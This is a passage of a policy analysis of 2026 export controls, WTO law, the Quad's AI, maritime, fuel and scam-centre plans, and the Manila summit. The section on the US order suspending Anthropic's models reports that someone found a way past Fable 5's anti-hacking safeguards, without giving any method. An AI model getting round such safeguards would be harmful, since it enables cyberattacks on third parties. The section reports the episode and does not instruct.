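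The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's quotas and export taxes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource and limiting pollution. It did restrict mining at home, but the WTO's judges concluded in 2014 that the quotas served industrial policy by keeping materials available for manufacturers inside China. China abolished the quotas and taxes in 2015.

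### Licences from 2023 to 2025

China has since relied mainly on export licences, which it justifies on national security grounds. The licences cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter tells the commerce ministry who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the material, and the ministry has 45 working days to decide. Officials can restrict supply by refusing applications or processing them slowly.

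In August 2023 the ministry began requiring export licences for gallium and for germanium, which is used in infrared lenses. China produces nearly all the world's new gallium and more than half its germanium. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers, along with antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants.

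The most damaging restriction began on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, when China started requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. China makes more than 90 percent of the world's strongest permanent magnets. In May, its magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Shortages led Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week and Suzuki to stop making its Swift in Japan. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within a month. Exports recovered over the summer, after Washington and Beijing agreed a truce.

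On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They added five rare earths to the list and covered certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if the Chinese material made up only 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for the most advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China paused these rules for one year.

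### Where the controls stand

On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, the ministry extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month it also extended the pause in its ban on metal sales to the United States, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported. But the controls that disrupted factories most are still in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the truce never covered the licences for the first seven rare earths.

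| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
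| Ban on dual-use exports that could strengthen Japan's military | January 2026 | In force |

A two-month extension gives China more leverage than a one-year pause because buyers face the next deadline almost immediately. But it also gives buyers a stronger reason to fund other suppliers.

### The 2026 measures against Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition under which Japanese forces may fight. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military and to anyone else in Japan who might use them to strengthen it. In February it banned dual-use exports to some Japanese organisations. It put 20 others, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list, saying it could not verify who would use the goods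 or how.

In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun defended the policy as lawful and said it was meant to thwart Japan's "remilitarization and attempt to possess nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China's position on safeguarding industrial, supply chains of critical minerals unchanged* (2026). Japan has no nuclear weapons and has long had a policy of not acquiring them.

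Guo said the ban is meant to change Japanese policy, which makes it easier to call it coercion. Refusing to supply another country's army is normal, and the Quad governments all do it. It is harder to judge how much the ban affects civilian companies. A magnet in a Subaru doesn't obviously strengthen Japan's armed forces, but almost any advanced material could do so indirectly, and Chinese officials decide which exports the ban covers.

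### China's reply to the Quad

Chinese scholars and state media responded to the Atlanta text within two days. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Deng and Chu that Washington describes its own export controls as national security measures but calls China's controls "economic coercion". Zhou Mi, a researcher at a think tank under the commerce ministry, asked who had disrupted supply chains first. He has a point about timing, since several of China's controls followed new American tariffs or chip rules within days.

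The Global Times editorial *'The Quad is not an anti-China coalition'* (2026) offered to take Rubio at his word but said the newspaper would judge the Quad by whether it excluded Chinese industries. China had replied similarly in June to the G7, a group of rich democracies, urging it to follow market rules after the group's own statement on rare earths, according to China Daily's *China urges G7 to follow market rules after statement on rare earths* (2026).

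The Quad ministers' complaint about overcapacity concerns cheap exports rather than restricted ones. An industry has overcapacity when it can make much more than it can sell at a price that covers its costs. The United States and the European Union argue that cheap state loans and local subsidies keep Chinese makers of steel, solar panels and electric cars expanding past that point, and that their exports then bankrupt foreign competitors. Such bankruptcies can make later export restrictions more effective, because customers have fewer other suppliers.

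Xin Qiang of Fudan University answered that the accusation reflects anxiety about competitive Chinese manufacturers, and that the United States subsidises its own chip industry. Both points have some merit. Cheap solar panels have also helped poorer countries. But China's leaders have promised since 2025 to curb destructive price wars and retire outdated factories, so they evidently see a problem too.

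### American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell its most advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. It wants to slow China's development of AI for military use. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan has to follow them. China took a similar approach to goods made abroad in its October 2025 rare-earth rules.

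The Commerce Department's newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes two main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it rents a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

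The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Large AI companies use far more, but a start-up could train a useful specialised model with 760.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop customers from getting around existing limits by renting chips in third countries. Under those limits, a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Johor without shipping anything to China. American officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips.

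Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where the Quad wants to spread AI. The rule makes American-owned data centres there easier to supply than locally owned ones. Malaysia, for example, accepted an American offer to support its sovereign AI cloud the day before the rule took effect. The cloud's supplier will probably need a licence for the chips if a Malaysian company owns the servers, but may not if an American cloud company owns them. Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

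Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, the day the Quad leaders met, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). That description fits the penalties better than the licence requirement, which is mainly meant to keep chips from China. Stan reports that the department could impose import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion. Either would be trade pressure meant to change those countries' policies.

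### The withdrawal of two AI models in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable AI, with safeguards against its use for hacking. A more capable version, Mythos 5, was available only to selected users. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice.

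The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic that somebody had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the risk had "a factual basis", because the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

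There was a case for acting quickly and in private, because if the bypass did unlock a powerful hacking tool, continued access would add to the danger, and publishing the evidence could teach others how to use the bypass. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release a few days earlier.

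It is also unclear whether Lutnick had the power to do this. Customers use such models over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to regulate remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

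The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

### What trade law allows

Under Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, governments may tax exports but generally may not ban them or limit them by quota or licence. China also gave up most export taxes when it joined the WTO in 2001. Delays in issuing licences can break the rule too. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan partly because its officials took up to three months to issue export licences for computer chips.

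The treaty has three main exceptions. A government may temporarily restrict exports of food or other essential products to deal with a critical shortage. It may also restrict exports to conserve a natural resource that could run out, provided it limits production or consumption at home too, but it may not use this exception for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation. That phrase is the closest in the treaty to the ministers' wording. Finally, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security, in cases such as supplies for armed forces or an emergency in international relations.

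China and the United States both justify their export restrictions on security grounds. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on goods passing through from Ukraine, a WTO panel said that governments have wide freedom to define their security interests, but that WTO panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it. The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether security justifies a measure.

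WTO judges are unlikely to settle the dispute. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022 and has not obtained a ruling. The WTO's appeals court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments, so a government that loses can stall the case by appealing. Using a model over the internet is probably a service, so the June order would fall under a separate treaty on trade in services, which has a similar security exception.

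### Testing whether a restriction is arbitrary

Without a court, it is more practical to judge a restriction by four questions. Did buyers get notice? Did the government publish criteria that let them predict its decisions? Does the measure address the risk the government named? Does it treat similar countries and companies alike? The GATT sets some of the same standards, requiring governments to publish their trade rules promptly and apply them impartially.

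| Measure | Notice | Published criteria | Link to the stated risk | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in shipments to Japan, 2010 (disputed) | None | None | No risk stated | Japan only |
| China's licences for seven rare earths, 2025 | None | Clear list of products, vague grounds for refusal | Plausible, since missiles use the magnets | All countries on paper |
| China's ban on military-related exports to Japan, 2026 | None | Very broad | Strong for the army, weak for carmakers | Japan only |
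| US chip rule, November 2026 | Three days, with 90 for existing data centres | Detailed | Strong | Five countries singled out, American companies exempt |
| US order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | None | None | Plausible, but evidence undisclosed | All foreigners, one company |

The American chip rule is the best of these restrictions. The Commerce Department published numerical limits, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's weakest point is its exemption for American companies, which looks like commercial favouritism, though officials can answer that companies based in the United States are easier to inspect and punish.

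China's rare-earth licences are harder to judge because their effect depends heavily on how officials handle applications. European car-parts makers said in June 2025 that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications they had filed since April. A new licensing office could cause such a backlog unintentionally. But China eased exports as part of a trade truce, which weakens the security argument for the licences, because lower American tariffs don't make rare-earth magnets less useful in missiles.

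The same objection applies to Washington. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from sales of a less powerful AI chip to China in return for export licences, although the payment doesn't make the chip less useful to an army. In November 2025, the United States also paused a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, as part of the same deal that paused China's October rules. A government willing to trade away a control for something unrelated probably wasn't using it only for security.

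The order to Anthropic is weakest on notice and criteria. In *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'", lawyers noted that the government often sends such private letters about particular buyers but had never sent one so broad. They also couldn't tell why the government had singled out Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

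Chen's charge of double standards is therefore fair for the June order but much weaker for the chip rule. It also doesn't excuse the ban on Japan, which is much too broad for its stated purpose.

### What the June order means for countries that rely on American AI

Lutnick made no exception for allies, so users in Japan and Australia also lost access, although the risk he named came from countries such as China and Russia. In November his department gave data centres that serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, far more warning than Anthropic's Japanese customers had received.

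The practical harm was probably small. Fable had been public for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Most projects that the Quad might fund, such as a translation tool for a clinic, don't need the newest model. The precedent matters more, because a future order could affect a model that a hospital or tax office has used for a year.

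Foreign politicians drew that lesson quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In India, Tejasvi Surya, an MP from the governing party, complained that Washington had cut off every foreigner "overnight, without notice" and said India had no alternative to building its own AI, according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). The Indian government began to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Others in India proposed a fund of $5 billion a year or wider use of open-source models, according to Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026). Smaller countries have good reason to want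 a fallback too, if even India, a Quad member, wants one.

The order also works against Washington's own plans. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the United States will struggle to export its full range of AI technology if it refuses foreigners the most advanced models. The administration can reply that it restored access within three weeks, and that no responsible government would leave a dangerous hacking tool online to reassure customers. Some allies might even trust American AI more if they believed Washington would act on a serious flaw, but they would need to know what counts as one. The department had a published export category for the weights of advanced models, but never enforced it and abolished it in November. Foreign customers still can't look up when a model might need a licence.

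Given China's record, they have little reason to expect better from Beijing. Their safest protection is to run an open-weight model on their own computers, though it may be less capable than the best commercial service, and they would still need foreign chips to expand. A cheaper precaution is to design each system so it can switch to another company's model, and to test the replacement in advance.

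The Quad could help by paying for such backups. The United States could also promise to give notice before it cuts off a public service in a partner country, with an exception for emergencies and a quick way to appeal. Neither step would require Washington to relax its controls on China.

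## Sea lanes, ports, fuel and scam centres

A government can also interrupt trade by closing a sea route, as Iran did in 2026. In Atlanta, the ministers called it an "absolute necessity" to protect navigation in the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, ChinaTechNews reports. They also described work on patrols, ports, fuel and crime. They announced no budget for any of it, but most of the plans have at least a date or a place:

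| Plan | Named project | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll-free passage through the straits | None | None | Hormuz traffic still far below normal |
| Coast guard observer voyage | Chennai to Perth | 25 September to 7 October 2026 | Completed |
| Maritime surveillance | Sea Dragon exercise | 2027 | Planned |
| Port modernisation | Suva, Lautoka and Rokobili, in Fiji | None | Donors involved, no completion date |
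| Fuel reserves | Quad Fuel Security Forum | September 2026 | First forum over |
| Disaster relief logistics | Exercise at RIMPAC, a US-hosted naval drill | Probably 2028 | Officials drafting procedures |
| Action against scam centres | None | None | No joint operation announced |

### Shipping through the three straits

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. It is 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest and used to carry about a fifth of the world's traded oil. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, which responded by blocking most traffic through the strait. Asian countries soon ran short of fuel, and by March drivers in Hanoi were queuing for petrol. The crisis has killed 24 seafarers.

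Traffic picked up in June after an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, according to Arab News' *The Strait of Hormuz's future is unsettled even as more ships venture* (2026). But fighting resumed on 8 July, and the following week the United States reimposed a naval blockade on ships going to and from Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Fewer than 20 vessels cross Strait of Hormuz amid blockades* reports 192 crossings in one week of August, about 27 a day. By 22 October the average was 3.1 commercial ships a day, down from 84.8 before the crisis, according to *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026) on the tracking site hormuz.now. Another 504 ships were waiting outside.

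Traffic improved little after the Atlanta meeting. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported in early December that traffic was at 6 percent of a prewar level of about 138 ships a day, or about eight ships a day. The two prewar figures differ, presumably because the trackers count different kinds of ship. Both counts also miss ships that sail with their transponders off, as captains worried about missiles may well do, so the true numbers are higher.

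The Bab el-Mandeb Strait lies between Yemen and the Horn of Africa, at the southern end of the Red Sea, on the route to the Suez Canal. Starting in November 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, attacked more than 100 merchant ships in the area and sank four. At the start of 2026, most large container lines were still sending most of their ships around Africa, which adds about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe.

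### Tolls and the law of the sea

In March, Iran began demanding payment for safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Swindlers were soon selling shipowners fake transit papers for cryptocurrency, and in May Iran set up an authority to issue official ones. According to Czuleger (2026), in *Can Iran Toll the Strait of Hormuz?*, a parliamentary committee approved fees on 23 August for "maritime services" to ships from "authorized" countries, payable in rials or any other currency Iran chose. The full parliament had not yet voted.

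A shipowner might well choose to pay the toll. A supertanker carries about 2 million barrels of oil, so even a $1 million fee would add only 50 cents a barrel, much less than the cost of waiting for months. The Quad's larger worry is that other coastal states might copy a successful toll. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May Penny Wong declared Australia's "opposition to any tolling proposition".

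In Atlanta, the ministers appealed to international law "as reflected in" the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They used this wording because neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the convention. The United States accepts its navigation rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Under the convention, all countries' ships and aircraft have a right of "transit passage" through international straits such as Hormuz. The coastal states may set shipping lanes and safety rules, but they may not suspend passage. Iran argues that only parties to the convention have this right, and that others have the older and narrower right of "innocent passage", which a ship loses if it threatens the coastal state's security. The difference matters a lot for warships and military aircraft but very little for tolls, because even under innocent passage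 a government may not charge a foreign ship merely for sailing by. It may charge only for specific services to that ship, such as a tow, and must charge ships of all countries on the same terms.

Iran seems to be aiming for this exception by calling its fees payment for services. But what it first offered in return included protection from confrontations with its own military vessels, which is hard to call a service. Charging only "authorized" countries also suggests that others may not pass at all. Egypt and Panama can charge tolls because their canals are man-made. In the straits of Malacca and Singapore, Japan and other users share costs lawfully by contributing voluntarily to lights, buoys and safety work.

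Iran's better argument is that it is at war. A country at war may stop enemy ships and search neutral ones for military cargo, but it may not charge everyone else for passage. The American blockade also made the Quad's call for "unhindered passage" awkward, because the United States was stopping some ships while asking Iran to let others through. Blockading an enemy's ports can be lawful, however, and this blockade doesn't apply to a tanker sailing from Kuwait to India.

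ChinaTechNews pointed out that the ministers named only waterways in West Asia and left out the South China Sea, which earlier Quad statements had addressed. The ministers did discuss the South China Sea in Atlanta. India has a direct interest in Hormuz because much of its energy and fertiliser comes through the Gulf. All four governments could therefore agree easily on that passage, and it didn't risk offending China.

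### From Chennai to Perth

The Quad-at-Sea Ship Observer Mission puts coast guard officers from all four countries on one ship. The first lasted five days in the summer of 2025, when officers sailed from Palau to Guam on an American cutter, according to the Japan Coast Guard's *First ever a Quad-at-Sea Ship Observer Mission conducted by coast guard* (2025). India hosted the second, which left Chennai on 25 September 2026 and reached Fremantle, the port of Perth, on 7 October.

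According to Times of Oman's *Quad nations strengthen maritime cooperation during Indian Ocean mission* (2026), the officers trained in search and rescue, pollution response, law enforcement and boarding other vessels during the 13-day voyage. Rear Admiral Brett Sonter, who commands Australia's Maritime Border Command, said the mission helped build trust and improved the countries' ability to respond together. A commander in his position would be expected to praise the mission, but the training is useful because officers who have searched a ship together should find it easier to cooperate in an emergency.

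The mission doesn't give anyone new legal powers, so an Indian officer aboard an American cutter can't arrest a fishing crew in Fijian waters. To make such an arrest, a coastal state needs its own officer on the ship and an agreement with the ship's government. The United States has these "shiprider" agreements with about a dozen Pacific island countries, including Fiji. The Quad could invite officers from these countries on the next voyage.

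### How shared data and patrol aircraft find a ship

The ministers launched the Indo-Pacific Maritime Surveillance Collaboration in New Delhi in May, with an initial focus on the Indian Ocean. It adds to a 2022 partnership that gives countries in the region ship-tracking data. ThePrint's *Maritime security & domain awareness, port infra, energy* (2026) describes the data as "near-real-time" and meant to help combat illegal fishing and trafficking. India's information centre in Gurugram, near New Delhi, is the hub for the Indian Ocean, according to The Week (2026).

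A coastal state could use the two together like this:

1. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and satellites and shore stations pick up the signals.
2. Radar satellites detect ships whether or not they are broadcasting, even at night or through cloud.
3. Analysts match the two sets of positions. Any ship on the radar image without a matching broadcast is unidentified.
4. A patrol aircraft flies to the spot, and its crew photographs the ship's name and fishing gear.
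5. Officials check the name against their list of licences and, if necessary, send a patrol boat.

Aircraft are valuable because the areas are so large. Fiji controls fishing in about 1.3 million square kilometres of sea. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour, with radar that covers 100 kilometres on each side, could sweep the whole area in about 11 hours. A patrol boat that travels at 25 kilometres an hour and sees 20 kilometres on each side would need 54 days.

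Fresh data reduces the search area further. After three hours, a boat that moves at 20 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 60 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres, or less than 1 percent of Fiji's zone. After a day, the circle is more than half the size of the zone, and the satellite image is of little use.

But unidentified boats are only a small part of the fishing problem in the Pacific. The consultancy MRAG Asia Pacific estimated in *The Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing in the Pacific Islands Region* (2021) that misreporting, mostly by licensed vessels, made up about 90 percent of the illegal and unreported tuna catch, and unlicensed fishing about 5 percent. An aircraft crew can't see that a licensed captain has recorded the wrong weight of fish. Deck cameras and port inspections are better at detecting that.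 Surveillance flights are more useful against smugglers and in searches for missing boats.

### The 2027 exercise

The first exercise under the new scheme will take place at Sea Dragon 2027, according to IANS's *India anchors Quad maritime security push* (2026). 日本時事新聞 describes Sea Dragon as a multinational patrol-aircraft drill hosted by the US Navy. In Manila, the leaders endorsed the plan for P-8 aircraft, which the United States, India and Australia fly, to operate with Japanese P-3Cs. Officials and outside experts from the region are due to discuss maritime monitoring at a symposium in early 2027.

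*Quad Takes Security Seriously With Maritime Exercise* (Khan, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the group was taking security seriously, "perhaps for the first time". Aircraft from all four countries, along with Canadian ones, already took part in Sea Dragon in 2021, so the main change is that they will now fly together as the Quad.

Sea Dragon crews mainly practise hunting submarines. Their radar and cameras can also find fishing boats, but the choice of exercise suggests that the four governments also want to track China's navy. Some coastal states may therefore hesitate to share their data. The Quad could reassure them by letting each government decide who sees information about its waters.

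### Fiji's ports

The ministers announced in May that they would work with Fiji on its ports. ThePrint described this as the first coordinated Quad port initiative, which is more accurate than *The Washington Times*'s "first joint regional infrastructure project", because the mobile network in Palau was under way three years earlier. Jaishankar attributes the choice of Fiji partly to the four countries' complementary strengths there.

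By the Atlanta meeting, the plan had three named sites: Suva, Rokobili and Lautoka, which is on the west coast of the main island. 日本時事新聞 reports that Australia's government and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that gives grants to developing countries, are involved. The ministers did not announce what anyone would build, who would pay for it or when it would be finished, and they did not describe a role for India or Japan. The doubts of the sceptics whom Siow quoted in the spring therefore remain reasonable, although the plan has gained a list of sites and two donors in five months.

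Ports are expensive. A new one in Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, was budgeted at roughly $80 million and ran years late. The Asian Development Bank, Australia and a UN-backed climate fund helped pay for it, but China Harbour Engineering, a Chinese state-owned company, won the construction contract. If the Quad wants to avoid a Chinese contractor in Fiji, it may have to pay more, as its members probably did for the East Micronesia Cable.

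### The fuel forum

In the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Statement on Indo-Pacific Energy Security* (2026), the four governments recognised that disruptions to oil, gas and fertiliser markets fall heavily on the region. In May, Rubio said the US Department of Energy would host the first Quad Fuel Security Forum. The governments held it in September and discussed how to strengthen their oil reserves. The ministers reported no agreement to buy, store or share fuel.

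Members of the International Energy Agency must normally hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Japan has long held much more, while Australia had fallen short for over a decade before the crisis. India's government reserve can hold about nine days of national consumption, though the country's oil companies hold more.

A reserve lasts longer if only some imports stop. If a country with 90 days of stocks loses 40 percent of its imports and keeps consuming as before, the stocks last 90 ÷ 0.4 = 225 days. The Hormuz crisis had lasted 245 days when the ministers met in Atlanta. Reserves therefore give a country time to find other suppliers and cut consumption, but they can't replace the Gulf's oil indefinitely.

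Larger Quad reserves might not help the rest of the region. If Japan and India buy extra oil during a shortage, they push up the price for Fiji and Vietnam. They could avoid this by filling their reserves after prices fall. The four governments could also promise to lend fuel to small island countries, which need very little by comparison. Whether they make that promise would be a good test of the next forum, for which the ministers gave no date.

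### Losses to scam centres

Scam centres are compounds, many of them in Myanmar and Cambodia, where criminal groups run online fraud. Recruiters advertise well-paid office jobs, then take the applicants' passports and force them to message strangers abroad. The worker befriends a victim over weeks and persuades them to put money into a fake investment site. The Quad ministers said these groups steal tens of billions of dollars a year from people in the four countries.

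Official figures for 2024 come to somewhat less:

| Country | Reported losses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least $10 billion | Scams from Southeast Asia |
| India | About $2.7 billion | All cyber fraud |
| Australia | About $1.3 billion | All scams |
| Japan | About $1.3 billion | Phone, investment and romance fraud |

The total is about $15 billion. The last three figures include fraud unrelated to scam centres, but many victims never report their losses, so the ministers' estimate is plausible.

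The ministers "committed to dismantling these operations", which is firmer language than they used for the AI money, but IANS noted that they named no enforcement operations and set no timetable. In May, the Quad ministers had expressed concern about the effect of Myanmar's civil war on the spread of such crime. The war makes dismantling the scam compounds much harder, because armed groups control much of the border area where they stand and foreign police can't simply go in.

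The known successes have come from individual governments. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to seize bitcoin worth about $15 billion. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 but sent him to China. China has reason to pursue these groups because they also defraud and traffic its citizens, and it has more influence in Cambodia and Myanmar than the Quad does. The four Quad governments may have to work with China to close compounds.

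Quad governments have more power over the services that the scam centres use. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity to several Myanmar border towns, but many compounds had generators and satellite internet. That October, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Quad governments could press banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and social media companies to cut off the centres too, without sending anyone across a border.

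## The leaders' summit in Manila and the debate over the Quad

Trump, Modi, Anthony Albanese of Australia and Sanae Takaichi of Japan met in Manila on 17 November 2026, seventeen days after the Atlanta meeting. It was the first Quad summit since September 2024 and the first outside the member countries. Anadolu's *Takimi i parë në nivel liderësh i grupit Quad* (2026) noted that it was also Trump's first in either term. However, the leaders only began meeting in March 2021, two months after his first term ended.

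### Why there was no summit in 2025

India was due to host the leaders in 2025 but didn't, and news outlets give different reasons. Anadolu blames scheduling difficulties. The Korea Times blames worsening relations between India and the United States over tariffs, oil sanctions and visa restrictions. According to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi*, Trump declined to travel without a trade deal.

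The trade dispute explains the delay more convincingly than busy calendars, which can account for weeks but hardly for more than a year. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of which was a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. A month later Trump set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. About 70 percent of those visas go to Indians.

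The Philippines was hosting ASEAN's meetings from 16 to 18 November, so the four Quad leaders could meet in Manila without Trump having to visit India.

The date also fell just before Trump was due to go on to Shenzhen for a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, and his third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, told the South China Morning Post that the timing was "less about deliberately signalling to China" than about strengthening Washington's negotiating position. The partners had their own reasons to want to speak to Trump before he met Xi. The Star reports that he had openly suggested using Taiwan as a bargaining chip with Beijing. Such a bargain would be especially awkward for Takaichi, whose remarks about defending Taiwan had led China to restrict exports to Japan.

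### Comparing the Manila and Atlanta texts

The leaders' joint press release is only about 500 words long, compared with several thousand for their Wilmington declaration in 2024. They kept the Atlanta plans for AI and business but dropped most of the detail:

| Subject | Ministers in Atlanta | Leaders in Manila |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Over $85 million, partly through the Accelerator | Support for the Accelerator, no sum |
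| Export restrictions | Grave concern, plus a complaint about overcapacity | Grave concern, nothing on overcapacity |
| Business forum | No date | Early 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | Further support after an officials' meeting | "Enhanced" cooperation, no programme |
| Cables | Secure routes and shared practices | Electricity cables and new Indian Ocean projects |
| Critical minerals | $10 million from the United States for recovery from waste | A general reference to supply chains |
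| Chips and mobile networks | Mapping of chokepoints, choice of priority countries | No mention |
| Fiji's ports, fuel reserves and scam centres | Separate plans for each | No mention |

*Quad leaders flag 'economic coercion', oppose unilateral actions undermining peace* (Mukherjee and Mehta, 2026), a Reuters report, led with the leaders' warnings. Their warning against changing the status quo by force or coercion repeated wording the ministers had used in May. But the ministers had also condemned ramming and the unsafe use of water cannons in the East and South China Seas. The leaders mentioned neither sea, although they were meeting in the Philippines, whose ships have repeatedly faced Chinese water cannons. They may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with China just before the Shenzhen talks, or to keep the text short.

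The missing plans for minerals are surprising because Albanese said in his opening remarks that the leaders would discuss critical minerals and rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Put Critical Minerals and AI on Manila Agenda* (2026). Officials can still work on plans left out of the short text under the ministers' instructions, but they have a stronger reason to finish those that a president or prime minister has endorsed by name.

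The leaders endorsed the AI scheme in their joint text but did not mention the $85 million. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes them on its website as "welcoming progress on the AI Accelerator", although they reported no progress on it in the joint text.

The leaders acknowledged that cyber incidents in the region were rapidly increasing in number and scale. Jha reports that senior cyber officials had met in October, and the four countries had already agreed on joint principles for secure software in 2023. The leaders did not say what the "enhanced" cooperation would add, such as a shared warning system or a team to help a country under attack.

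The leaders also condemned terrorism, "including cross-border terrorism". Indian officials use that phrase for attacks they blame on groups based in Pakistan, so India had reason to welcome it, although the leaders did not name Pakistan.

### The business forum and the export credit agencies

The first Quad Business Leaders' Forum will take place in Mumbai, according to Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026). It will bring executives together with officials and policy experts, partly to promote commercial deals. Open Magazine's *Quad summit in Manila* (2026) suggests that stronger business links could help companies find new suppliers and investment opportunities.

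A forum costs little to hold and gives India a Quad event to host after the summit it missed. Its results will be hard to judge. Companies often save announcements for such occasions, so a long list of deals signed in Mumbai wouldn't show how many would have happened without the forum. The Quad already has an investors' network that tries to channel private money into technology, and the leaders did not explain how the forum would differ.

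The ministers had said that the export credit agencies would meet in Tokyo on 18 November. By early December, the four governments had apparently neither announced a result nor confirmed that the meeting took place. Officials often hold technical meetings without publicity, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that the meeting failed.

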